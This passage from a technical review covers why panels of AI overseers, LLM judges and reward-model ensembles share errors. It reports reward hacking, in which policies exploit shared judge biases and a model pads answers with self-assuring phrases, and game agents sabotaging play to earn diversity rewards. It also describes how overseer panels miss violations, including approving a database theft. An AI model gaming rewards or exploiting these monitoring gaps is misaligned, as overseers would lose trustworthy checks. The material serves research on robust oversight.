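Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a broader test. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests. A program, or a vote, counted as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 when three programs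 voted and 0.91 when five did.

They then compared the gain with what independent failures would have allowed:

share of ideal gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members)

Voting among three programs achieved 0.43 of the ideal gain, and voting among five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, these shares fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for unconventional solutions. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, as expected from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

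Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from how they measure the benefit of voting. Ron and colleagues report how much failures fell, while Nogueira and colleagues report how far the gain fell short of what independent failures would have produced. By the all-or-nothing standard, 56% of single versions in Ron's study had no failures, compared with 68% of groups of three. If each version's failures had been scattered at random over the inputs, roughly 89% of groups would have had none. On this rough estimate, voting achieved a little under 0.4 of the ideal gain, close to Nogueira's 0.43.

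The choice of problems matters too. More than half of the agents' versions of the missile program were flawless, so a group of three often had two flawless versions. Nogueira and colleagues dropped 342 problems as too easy and 824 as too hard, leaving problems where partial mistakes were common. They also used several smaller or older models, some of which repeatedly made the same simple errors.

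Neither study provides strong evidence for adding weaker models to a good one. In Nogueira's data, the most reliable pair of models reached 0.97, while the best model alone reached 0.98. Using different models helped in this study, but not enough to make up for a large difference in quality. The company with three overseers should therefore compare its panel with its best single overseer as well as with the average one.

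### What a shared specification does

In each of these experiments, all the programmers worked from the same specification. Knight and Leveson had revised theirs after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they believed that none of the common faults came from it. Ron and colleagues still found an ambiguity. Programmers could calculate an angle in either of two ways that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers in borderline cases at the program's limited precision. Some programmers used one method and the reference program used the other, so the count of failures partly depends on which method the researchers adopted. The much more common circle mistake was an error in geometry and did not come from this ambiguity.

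An error in the specification would have been worse, and these tests would not have detected it. If the document had stated a condition wrongly, every version that implemented it correctly would have repeated the error, and so would the reference program. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, an input affected by such an error has a difficulty of 1, and adding versions does not help. An overseer's specification is the set of rules that the principal gives it. If the company's rules mistakenly allow any transfer labelled as a backup, three overseers from three model families will all approve the theft of the customer database under that label, and tests marked against the same rules will count all three verdicts as correct.

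Rewriting a specification in another form offers little protection if the same person does it. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages, all written by one author, and call the specifications' independence "syntactic only". Another project compared two independent specifications mathematically, which let the researchers find and repair errors in them before anyone wrote the programs.

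Keeping the teams apart can make specification errors harder to find. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Knight and Leveson's students could send questions by email, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. A principal could let each overseer ask questions about the rules in the same way, without seeing the others' verdicts.

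## Panels of language models acting as judges

A panel of overseers is like a set of separately written programs, except that its members produce judgements. A judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Developers often take a majority vote over several judges from different companies.

### Nine judges and a thousand sentence pairs

Kohli tested nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven model families. In the main task (MNLI), a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. Two other datasets also had 100 human labels per item. In SNLI, judges do the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. Kohli drew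 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares of items on which people disagreed a little, moderately and a lot.

On the main task, the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. This panel was worth 2.18 independent judges by the formula for effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently.

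Some of these mistakes are debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third on which the human annotators disagreed most, and on average 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation among the judges. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
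|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choose the better of two replies) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did better than the panel on three of the four tasks, though a principal would need some correct answers to find out which judge that was. The last column comes from a simulation in which the judges err independently of one another, but each keeps its usual mistakes and makes more of them on items that divide people. Allowing for human disagreement in this way explained only 7% of the gap on the main task. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because their model concerns items that are hard for the programs, and an item can be hard for language models without being hard for people. But it does mean that a principal can't find the panel's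 weak spots just by asking which cases people find difficult.

Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the same votes with more sophisticated methods, though no weighting can correct an item that every judge gets wrong. One established method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the pattern of votes alone. Another uses known answers to give more weight to accurate judges. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any task, and Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on the main task to 70.7%. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

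Using models from different companies reduced the correlation between judges' errors only slightly, from about 0.44 for pairs from the same company to 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Rewording the instructions had almost no effect, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the panel to 1.94 effective votes.

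*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found the same limit in a much larger panel. On the same three datasets, its 32 models provided between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The paper also compared the panel's split of votes with the split among the hundred people. By that measure, the 32 models were equivalent to 2.3 randomly chosen people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI.

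### Which models share their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied what makes two models err alike. They used answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For each pair of models on a leaderboard, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On HELM, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where questions have more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

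A regression then separated the influence of several features. Two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 2 percentage points more often on HELM and 7 points more often on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. Even between unrelated models, agreement on wrong answers rose by about 14 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

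These features explained between 34% and 61% of the variation, so a principal can't reliably predict shared errors from a list of suppliers. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong.

### A measure of similarity that allows for accuracy

Goel and colleagues proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), a single measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, as an alternative to error consistency. Error consistency, described earlier, corrects for accuracy but treats two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores confidence, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts the same as one that is 99% sure.

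The calculation starts with the probability that each model gives to each option of a multiple-choice question. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for every option and adding up the products gives the chance that they would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions is the observed agreement:

observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option)

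Next comes the agreement to expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Write a₁ and a₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and n for the number of options in a question. Unrelated models are both right with probability a₁a₂. When both are wrong, they pick the same one of the n−1 wrong options by luck:

chance = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂) × average of 1/(n−1)

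CAPA then combines the two in the same way as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Both are right on 60, each is the only one right on another 10, and both are wrong on 20. Each has an accuracy of 0.7, so chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they choose the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20 shared errors, observed agreement is 0.72 and CAPA is 0.20/0.48 = 0.42. CAPA would be 0.17 if their wrong answers never matched and 0.58 if they always did. Error consistency is 0.52 in all three cases.

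For yes-or-no verdicts without probabilities, CAPA and error consistency are identical, because two wrong verdicts on the same question can't differ. The company with three overseers would therefore learn more from CAPA than from error consistency only if the overseers reported their confidence.

### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to others in its group from different developers. On both tests they used, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend, and its cause remains unknown.

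The same pattern appears in much newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a later version of RewardBench. Each model chose the better reply 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges amounted to 1.41 effective votes. Five small open-weight models averaged 66% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

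This doesn't make the small models a safer panel. Two judges that each err on 8% of cases, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, are both wrong on about 5% of cases. Two that each err on 34%, with a correlation of 0.20, are both wrong on about 16%.

Mistakes in the answer key could also account for part of the trend. Good judges will all reject a wrong answer in the key, and each will be marked wrong for it. If 3% of the key were wrong, judges with a true accuracy of 95% and independent errors would show an error correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their small models, but small models make so many errors of their own that the result is weak evidence about the best ones.

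### Favour without a bargain

Similarity affects which answers judges accept as well as how they vote together. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. More accurate models were also more similar to the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

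This can happen when researchers use one model's answers as the key for grading others, as Kim and colleagues did, because a model that makes the same mistake as the judge gets credit for it. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of questions and the other model on 60%, with both wrong on 16%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge wrongly credits the other model with 9.6% of the questions. It also wrongly rejects the 4% that only the other model got right, so the model scores 65.6% instead of 60%. In the study, judges overrated most models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

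To a principal, an overseer that consistently approves some of a similar agent's bad work looks much like a colluding one. If the developer also trains the agent on the overseer's scores, training can reinforce the mistakes they share. But the judge approves a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. It gains nothing from leniency and doesn't need information about whose work it is judging. Rewarding the judge for finding errors or preventing it from communicating with the agent would therefore leave the problem in place, while using a judge with different weaknesses could reduce it.

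### Why the judges who disagree most are a poor choice

A principal who picks the judges that disagree most often, hoping to get different weaknesses, will tend to pick inaccurate ones, as with the pairs of overseers compared earlier. This can make a majority vote much less accurate. Suppose a pool contains three strong judges that are right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and two weak ones that are right on 60%, all with independent errors. Two strong judges disagree on 18% of cases, a strong and a weak one on 42%, and two weak ones on 48%. The trio with the most disagreement has one strong judge and two weak ones, and its majority is right on 79% of cases, compared with 97% for three strong judges.

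Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses an identity that explains the problem. For any pair of judges,

average error rate = shared errors + ½ × disagreement

where shared errors are the cases that both get wrong and disagreement covers the cases that exactly one gets wrong. At a fixed level of accuracy, two points more disagreement means one point less shared error, which is what the principal wants. If accuracy is free to vary, though, disagreement can rise simply because the judges are wrong more often. Developers who train judges to differ have to guard against the same effect.

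He then examined all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four models drawn from a set of 30. One measure of diversity, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, was almost equivalent to low average accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Groups with more disagreement tended to gain less from voting. A vote among three models was more accurate than their best member in only 10% of cases, or 19% when he identified the best member on separate questions. Yet every group had at least one member that correctly answered some questions its best model got wrong. Once he allowed for accuracy, groups with fewer shared errors gained somewhat more from voting.

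Hossain and colleagues found that a panel can gain effective votes and still lose accuracy. They compared several panels on RewardBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of paired replies for judging safety:

| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
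| These three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| All six and five small open models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the three strongest judges beat the mixed panel, even though the mixed panel had nearly three times as many effective votes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the frontier models had lost most of their lead in accuracy, the mixed panel beat the strongest three by only about ten cases out of 300.

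A better approach is to require accuracy and look for diversity within that limit. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members, keeping only changes that improved the panel's accuracy. On all four datasets, they found replacements that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but repeated what other members contributed. Because they chose and scored the panels on the same items, some of the small gain in accuracy may be luck. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, build a panel one model at a time according to how much information each adds about the correct answer, and report better results than strong alternatives with the same number of model calls. Both methods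 require cases with known answers.

### Agents that check less when others are present

Even capable judges with different weaknesses may not help if each one does less because the others are there. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

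Teams chose less safe compromises than single agents, though the gap varied by model and task. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models. When the task was to build a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A principal therefore can't assume that a more capable model will avoid the problem, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

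Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Across all five models, adjusting for these behaviours shrank the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The evidence was weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The adjustment also can't prove that the missing checks caused the harm, and the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome.

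Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work.

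These were mostly agents building separate parts of a shared project, so the effect may be weaker among overseers who all review the same action. But it wouldn't have to be very strong to matter. Suppose each of the company's three overseers would miss 10% of violations alone, but skips its check on 40% of actions because two others are watching. Each then misses 46% of violations. Even if their misses are independent, 9.7% of violations get past all three, so the panel is hardly better than one overseer working alone.

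Diffusion of responsibility also makes collusion harder to diagnose. With either one, an overseer might report a planted violation when it works alone but let it pass in a panel. One way to tell them apart would be to make a single overseer clearly responsible for the verdict. That should restore the missing checks if diffusion was the cause, but a colluding overseer that gains from silence would still have a reason to stay silent.

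### Different evidence as well as different models

The judges in these panels read the same text. Different models may correct one another's misreadings, but they can't correct for errors or important omissions in the text itself. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives an example from A/B testing, in which a company shows users two versions of something to see which performs better. Judges that differed in model or instructions agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes, and sixteen votes carried as much information as 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. Their agreement seems to have reflected shared expectations about what works more than the actual results.

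Giving judges separate evidence can prevent errors that adding a different model can't. Suppose any one log of an agent's activity is misleading in 5% of cases. Three judges that read the same log will all be misled in those cases, however different the judges are. If each judge reads a different log, and the logs mislead independently, all three logs will be misleading in only one case in 8,000. Separate evidence doesn't replace different models, though, because judges that run on the same model may still misread accurate logs in the same way.

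In an experiment on payment approval, Zanolini found that a rule counting distinct sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule counting votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

Dividing the evidence among overseers can make each one less accurate. An overseer that sees only network traffic may miss a violation, or raise more false alarms because it can't see the innocent explanation. The evidence also has to come from independent sources. If the agent can edit both the command log and the traffic log, two overseers that read one each are both relying on the agent.

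## Ensembles of reward models trained to differ

The judges in these panels were finished models, so developers could only choose among them. A developer who trains the overseers can also make them differ on purpose, and much of the research on this concerns reward models. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer, and then gives any new answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the first is

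1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

Developers use the scores to train another model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several of the policy's answers. An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs the developer combines, usually by averaging.

A policy trained on a reward model's scores often learns to write answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should make this harder, because the other members may not overrate the same answers. Reward models can't collude, because they gain nothing from the scores they give and don't adjust them to what other members will do. Experiments on them therefore test only how diversity affects correlated failure, in which several members make the same error.

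### How disagreement lowers the error of an average

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much a group gains from disagreement when its members estimate a number. Write t for the true value, fᵢ for the answer of member i, and f̄ for the average of all the answers, which is the ensemble's answer. Each member's error has two parts:

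fᵢ − t = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − t)

Now square both sides and average over the members. The squares of the two parts remain, along with a cross term, 2(f̄ − t) times the average of (fᵢ − f̄). Deviations from an average cancel out, so the cross term is zero. Rearranging gives

(f̄ − t)² = average of (fᵢ − t)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their average spread around the ensemble's answer. In each row of this table, the truth is 10:

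| Members' answers | Average squared error | Spread | Ensemble's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 13 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 and 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 and 15 | 14.5 | 12.25 | 2.25 |
| 15 and 15 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Moving the lower answer from 8 to 7 makes that member worse but the ensemble better, because it adds 2.75 to the spread and only 2.5 to the average error. Moving the higher answer from 13 to 15 instead adds 6 to the spread but 8 to the average error, so the ensemble gets worse. Extra spread helps only if the members' average error rises by less than the spread does.

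The spread is never negative, so an average is at least as good as its typical member. It can still be worse than its best member, as many of the panels of judges were. A developer can measure the spread without knowing any right answers, but a small spread doesn't mean a small error. The members in the last row agree perfectly but are both wrong by 5.

### Rewarding members for standing apart

"We want the networks to disagree!" Krogh and Vedelsby wrote. They wanted this only if the networks' individual errors didn't grow, and they tried to achieve it by withholding different training examples from each network. In one experiment, five networks that were each trained without a different 40 of the 200 examples did no better as an ensemble than five trained on all 200.

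Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, made disagreement part of the training itself. In negative correlation learning, all the members train at the same time, and each one minimises its own squared error plus a penalty:

½(fᵢ − t)² + λ × (fᵢ − f̄) × (sum of fⱼ − f̄ over the other members)

Since deviations from the average sum to zero, the penalty works out as −(fᵢ − f̄)². It is therefore a bonus for standing apart from the average, and the weight λ determines how much the bonus counts. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, show that each training step then corrects a mixture of two errors:

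(1−λ) × (fᵢ − t) + λ × (f̄ − t)

At λ = 0, training corrects each member only for its own error, as in separate training, while at λ = 1 it corrects each member only for the ensemble's error. For the members that answer 8 and 13 when the truth is 10, separate training would push the 8 up and the 13 down. Training with λ = 1 pushes both down because their average of 10.5 is slightly too high, so the member that answers 8 moves further from the truth.

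If λ is above 1, a member's own error counts with the wrong sign, and training tends to drive the members apart without limit. Brown and colleagues prove that training has no minimum once λ reaches M/(M−1), where M is the number of members. That limit is 2 for two members and 1.07 for sixteen. In their experiments, the ensemble's error fell almost steadily as λ rose, until the networks' internal values became excessively large and the error rose sharply. Brown and colleagues suggest 1 as a practical limit for λ.

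Below that limit the method can work well. When predicting a chemical property, twelve small networks with λ at about 0.92 had a squared error of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for twelve trained separately. The gains were largest for big ensembles of very simple networks and shrank as the networks became more complex.

Negative correlation learning suits systems that use only their members' average output. It would be a poor way to train the company's three overseers, because any one of them can stop the agent, and training for the average can make individual verdicts less accurate. Agents that choose their own actions can also learn to game a diversity measure, which the networks in these experiments could not do.

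### Forced disagreement in large networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested whether encouraging disagreement still helps with larger networks in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four measures of disagreement and varying how strongly training encouraged or discouraged it. Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. Of the 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no clear effect on 29%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1% with moderate encouragement and to 70.2% with strong. Discouraging disagreement left 74% of the large-network ensembles in that test as good as before or better.

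This is because large networks are mostly confident and right. Suppose four networks each give the correct label a probability of 99%. They can disagree only if at least one of them lowers its probability, and if one drops to 60%, the average falls to 89%. Encouraging disagreement would do no harm if it affected only mistakes, but the training method would need a way to identify them. Abe and colleagues found that many of the predictions on which the method created the most disagreement would have been correct without it.

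Small networks have more to gain from being trained to differ because they have more errors and uncertain answers to spread across the ensemble. Large networks that estimate numbers can also benefit, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Reward scores are numbers without a fixed limit, so large reward models may benefit in this way. An overseer that must answer "violation" or "no violation" can't, because its answer can't overshoot the right one to offset another overseer's mistake.

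Mixing network designs avoids this harm because no member has to give up accuracy. Abe and colleagues compared over a thousand ensembles of existing networks and found that those with mixed designs did slightly better than those with a single design of the same quality. But using stronger networks helped far more, even though their predictions were more alike.

### Reward models with different random seeds

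Most of these experiments tested the ensembles on examples that resembled the training data. As a policy learns from reward models, its answers become less like the ones the reward models trained on. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how well ensembles cope with this. They trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting values and which part of a shared text collection they learned from. They then trained each copy five times on human preferences, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

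The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often preferred different answers. When two reward models from different copies of T5 chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks. Reward models from the same copy were more alike and more likely to overrate each other's choices.

These differences mattered when five reward models formed an ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to select summaries of Reddit posts, then measured how often the selected summary beat one that the policy produced without selection. It did so 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built from one copy of T5, and 90% with an ensemble built from five separately pretrained copies. Varying the underlying model helped more than varying only the later training, but it required training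 five language models from scratch. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model also ranked the ensembles above single reward models, but its judgments indicated more reward hacking than the larger reward model's did.

Policies trained against the ensembles still found errors that all the members shared:

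- The share of an assistant's answers that contained lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied much longer stretches of the original.
- Summaries trained to be factually accurate became short and vague, with fewer numbers.

The preference data contained only slight hints of some of these habits. For example, people had preferred somewhat longer summaries, and the policy made its summaries much longer still. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members can disagree about borderline answers like those they trained on, yet all make the same wrong guess about answers very different from those. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help when every member overrates an answer.

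Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to get more diversity without training several language models. Each member of their ensemble was the same model with its own small set of added weights. Different starting values alone left the members too similar, so the researchers added a training term that favoured sets of weights pointing in different directions. They then lowered the reward for answers on which the members disagreed, and reported less reward hacking. Because the training term acts on the weights, it doesn't directly encourage members to give different scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other ways to avoid training separate models, such as a shared network with several output layers, but members that share most of a network are also likely to share many of its errors.

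### Ready-made judges in place of reward models

Developers can now also use existing language models as judges during training, which lets them combine model families without training the judges themselves. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions, using judges that scored its answers against written criteria. The model scored 0.296 on a medical test after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, and 0.338 after training with DeepSeek-V3.1. Training on the average of the two judges' scores gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek alone.

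The ensemble did better when Liu and colleagues used disagreement to choose which answers to train on. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. Their best version reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On a science test the gain was much smaller, from 0.406 to 0.412. GPT-4o-mini graded the medical test and was also one of the training judges in some versions, which may have inflated those results.

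This method keeps any answer that both judges overrate, for example because it is long. Training with single judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek raised the average answer length from 1,610 characters to between 3,016 and 4,742. A direct penalty on length cut the average for one judge from 3,869 to 1,815 without lowering the test score. Developers can correct a shared error this way if they already know about it, but they can't discover it from the judges' scores.

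Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if the judges lacked this bias and long answers really were two points better. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between judges. To detect the shared part, the developer needs an outside check, such as a set of correct answers.

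They also calculate how much searching undoes the benefit of an ensemble. If a policy writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score, that score will overstate the answer's quality. For normally distributed errors, and apart from any error that affects all K answers equally, the expected overstatement is at most

σ × √(2 ln K / effective votes)

where σ is the typical size of one judge's error and ln is the natural logarithm. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges amounts to only two effective votes. Such a panel choosing among 1,024 answers has the same limit as a single judge choosing among 32.

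In a test with 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, Afrin and Shihab found that averaging five evaluators selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single evaluator did on average. No way of weighting the five clearly beat a plain average. The evidence is limited because only 3% of the attempts were correct. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models from separate training runs reduces reward hacking, but averaging can't remove an error that every run produces.

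Long training gives a policy far more opportunity to find such errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics. The model evaluated its own answers without an answer key, and its reward was the probability it assigned to an answer being correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to pad its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

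Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as the policy found faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Giving the original single evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had the answers to 1%.

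When the company trains an agent on its overseers' scores, it could likewise include past actions that its staff have investigated. These would help most against the kinds of violation the staff already know how to recognise.

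## Game-playing agents rewarded for being different

A game-playing agent chooses actions and responds to its partner, whereas a reward model only gives scores. A reward for being different can therefore change how the agent treats particular partners. Researchers have used such rewards to train agents for cooperative games, and some of the agents learned to earn them by sabotaging games on purpose.

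### Leagues of opponents

Population-based training trains many agents at once and lets the progress of each affect the others. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained networks side by side with different settings, such as how fast each one learns. Every so often, they replaced the weights and settings of a network that was doing badly with those of a better one, changed the settings slightly and continued training. This finds good settings quickly, but copying the best performers tends to make a population more alike, so it needs another source of variety.

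Variety matters in competitive games because an agent that practises only against itself can keep cycling through the same strategies. Inverse quotes DeepMind's example of rock-paper-scissors, in which an agent that prefers rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors and then back to rock. DeepMind instead trained AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, in a league of varied opponents. The league's main agents tried to beat everyone, while others, called exploiters, concentrated on exposing the main agents' flaws (DeepMind, 2019). AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

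Cooperative games lack this pressure because partners share one score, and neither gains by exposing the other's weaknesses. Agents that train together settle on a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating, and often fail with anyone who uses a different one. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve meals. An agent may learn to expect onions from its right and then fail with a partner who brings them from the left. Practising with partners that use different conventions should prevent this, so researchers looked for a way to produce such partners automatically.

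### High scores with a copy, low scores with others

Comparing agents' actions is a poor way to find different conventions. Two pairs of cooks can take different routes round the kitchen but divide the work in the same way, and could swap partners without losing any points. Researchers therefore compare an agent's score in self-play, where its partner is a copy of itself, with its score in cross-play, where its partner is an agent that trained separately. A low cross-play score suggests that the two agents use incompatible conventions.

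To add a new agent π to a collection, Sarkar and colleagues start from the objective

J(π, π) − α × J(π, π*)

where J is the average score of a pair, π* is the existing agent that works best with the new one, and α sets how much cross-play counts. Training maximises this quantity, so it rewards the new agent for doing well with its copy and badly with π*.

For example, suppose two players play a game of up to ten rounds, each choosing left, right or stop in every round. The pair scores a point whenever both choose the same direction, and the game ends as soon as either chooses stop. Suppose also that the collection contains one agent, which always chooses left, and that α is 1.

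| New agent | Score with a copy | Score with the always-left agent | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses left | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always chooses right | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Chooses right once, then left if its partner also chose right, otherwise stop | 10 | 0 | 10 |

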